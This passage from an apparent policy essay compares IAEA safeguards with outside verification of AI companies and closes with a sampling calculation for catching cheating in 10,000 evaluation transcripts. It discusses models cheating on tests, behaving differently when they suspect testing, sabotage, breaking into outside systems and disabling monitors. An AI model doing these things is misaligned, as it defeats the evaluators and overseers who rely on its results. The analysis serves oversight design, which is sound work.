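This checkpoint carries over almost unchanged. The main objection is that the IAEA's rights come from a binding agreement, while a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. A State can object to a particular inspector, but it cannot hire a different inspectorate. Iran's agreement did not get inspectors into the bombed plants, but it did make the refusal a breach that the Board could act on. A company that refuses an interview may only be embarrassed. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about limits on access, according to CNA. If companies accepted such terms in advance, their refusals would at least be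 easier to interpret.

### 5. Joint assessment

A State evaluation group is useful because its members compare evidence from different places. Krawec thinks this cross-checking is what makes the IAEA work, and suggests that AI verification combine open sources, voluntary disclosures by companies and outside activities such as measurements and inspections. She rates a public database of open-source information on AI as highly feasible, because nobody needs a company's permission to build it. She rates the feasibility of increased voluntary reporting as medium and that of confidential inventories of data center hardware as low, because only a central authority could demand the inventories.

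The closest existing counterpart is METR's report on the risk from AI agents inside four companies. METR designed the exercise to assess companies rather than single models, and to be repeated periodically rather than at each release. A team that followed one developer for years could notice, for instance, that incident reports had stopped while agent use had doubled.

Most evidence about an AI company comes from the company itself, and comparing three sources adds little if all of them draw on the same company logs. The IAEA can buy satellite images and compare one State's exports with another's imports. A group checking AI companies would have fewer outside sources, but anyone can test a model after its release, and an organization whose systems an agent breaks into has its own logs. Comparing sources therefore carries over, although the conclusions would be weaker until there was more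 outside evidence.

### 6. Committee and peer review

Before the IAEA draws a conclusion, a director and a committee who did not write the State evaluation report must review it. AI developers have internal reviewers, and some outsiders now check those reviewers' work. Anthropic gave METR (2026) its unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR assessed both the argument and the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. The IAEA has no equivalent outside review, because only its own staff see a State's full file.

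The weakness is that the same few organizations do several jobs. METR runs tests, reviews companies' reports and places staff inside companies. Its review of Anthropic's pilot report drew partly on its own earlier measurements of Claude models. The IAEA gives these roles to different people, though they all work for the same department.

AI companies also have more say over what their reviewers publish than States have over what the IAEA says about them. A State can respond to the IAEA's statements about it, but it does not approve them. CNA describes three tiers of access at Anthropic, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

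Few people are qualified to do this work, and a strict separation would exclude some of the best, but a partial separation would still help. Nobody should review a result that depends on their own test, and the reviewer should be able to send a report back and say publicly that it did so. Companies could still redact real secrets under those rules.

### 7. A named official's conclusion

Every year, the Director General issues a conclusion under his own name about each State, or reports that the IAEA could not reach one. In AI, the developer usually decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but no outside official has to issue a conclusion about each developer at a fixed time.

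Creating such a post would require no new technology. Like the Director General, the official could choose from a few standard conclusions, which would have to include "unable to conclude". Evaluation agents could prepare much of the evidence, but the official would have to be able to explain the conclusion without relying on a score. The need for such an explanation is also why the IAEA's 2025 workshop report rules out AI recommendations on safeguards conclusions.

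A signature could give the public false confidence, since nobody can measure an AI model's abilities as precisely as a laboratory weighs plutonium. The IAEA has the same serious problem, because its broader conclusion covers secret plants and it cannot calculate its chance of finding one.

The more important difference is that safeguards conclusions are about the past. The IAEA states that nuclear material remained in peaceful activities during the previous year, whereas a decision to release a model depends on a forecast of how millions of people will use it. An outside official could reasonably conclude that evaluators found no sign of covert sabotage in a company's internal use of AI over the past year, and list what the evaluators could not check. Certifying that the next model will be safe would go well beyond anything the Director General does.

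### 8. A governing body's finding

The Board of Governors can find a State in non-compliance because the State has signed an agreement and 35 governments have accepted the Board's right to judge it. There is no international agreement on what AI models must not do, and no body to enforce one. According to the Russian business site Inc. Russia, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI but have not agreed on the main questions. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose this kind of regulation, which they say would mostly protect the current market leaders from competition.

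The best argument that such a body could still emerge is historical. The IAEA's safeguards first covered a few small reactors and later whole countries, and Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The European Commission can already order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, so a public authority can make binding decisions about AI.

But the Commission enforces EU law, while the IAEA's Board depends on rival governments voting on each other's conduct. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. Speed is another problem, since the Board took almost 15 months to report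 Iran to the Security Council after finding it in non-compliance. In that time, a dangerous model that anyone could download would have been copied many times, and the Board could not recall the copies.

An international finding therefore does not work as a checkpoint for now. National regulators could make such findings sooner, and AI Frontiers recommends building on regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration and on international standards organizations.

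### Ten thousand tests and a clean sample

Whoever makes the final decision would rely mostly on transcripts that only software had checked. Suppose evaluation agents run 10,000 tests of a new model and software flags 200 of the transcripts. People read all 200, which takes 100 hours at half an hour each. Reading the other 9,800 would take 4,900 hours, so they read a random sample of n and find no cheating in it.

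If D of the 9,800 transcripts contain cheating, the chance of a clean sample is about

(1 − D/9,800)ⁿ

The table gives the largest D that a clean sample cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence. The figures include a small correction because the reviewers never read the same transcript twice. The last column is based on the assumption that 150 of the 200 flagged transcripts did contain cheating.

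| Unflagged transcripts read, all clean | Reading time | Cheating transcripts that could remain | Share of all cheating that the software could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 hours | 287 | 66% |
| 300 | 150 hours | 95 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 500 hours | 27 | 15% |
| 3,000 | 1,500 hours | 8 | 5% |

A sample of 300 unflagged transcripts with no cheating shows that less than 1 percent of all unflagged transcripts contain it. That could still leave up to 95 undetected cases, which is a lot compared with the 150 that the software caught. If they were spread evenly across tasks, they would raise the model's overall success rate by about one percentage point at most. If they were all among the longest tasks, they could change the model's time horizon considerably.

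The calculation also assumes that readers recognize cheating when they see it. If they noticed only 70 percent of it, a clean sample of 300 could leave almost 140 cases instead of 95. A tester could measure the readers' detection rate by mixing known cases into what they review.

How the reviewers choose the sample matters too. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 200 tasks with 50 runs each, and the model cheats in every run of one task, but the software flags none of them. A random sample of 200 transcripts would have about a 64 percent chance of including a cheating run. Reading one unflagged run of each task would take the same 100 hours and would be certain to include one.

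If they find one case in a random sample of 300, the best estimate is about 33 cases in the 9,800, and there could be around 150. They should then treat the software as unreliable for that kind of cheating, add the case to the known examples and search all the transcripts again.

No sample, however large, shows how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Reading transcripts at random is also a poor way to find a single serious event, such as a run in which the model broke into an outside system. A sample of 300 would have a 3 percent chance of including that run, and reviewers would have to read 9,310 of the 9,800 transcripts to raise the chance to 95 percent. A rule that flags every connection to an undeclared address would check all 10,000 runs, as long as the model could not switch it off.
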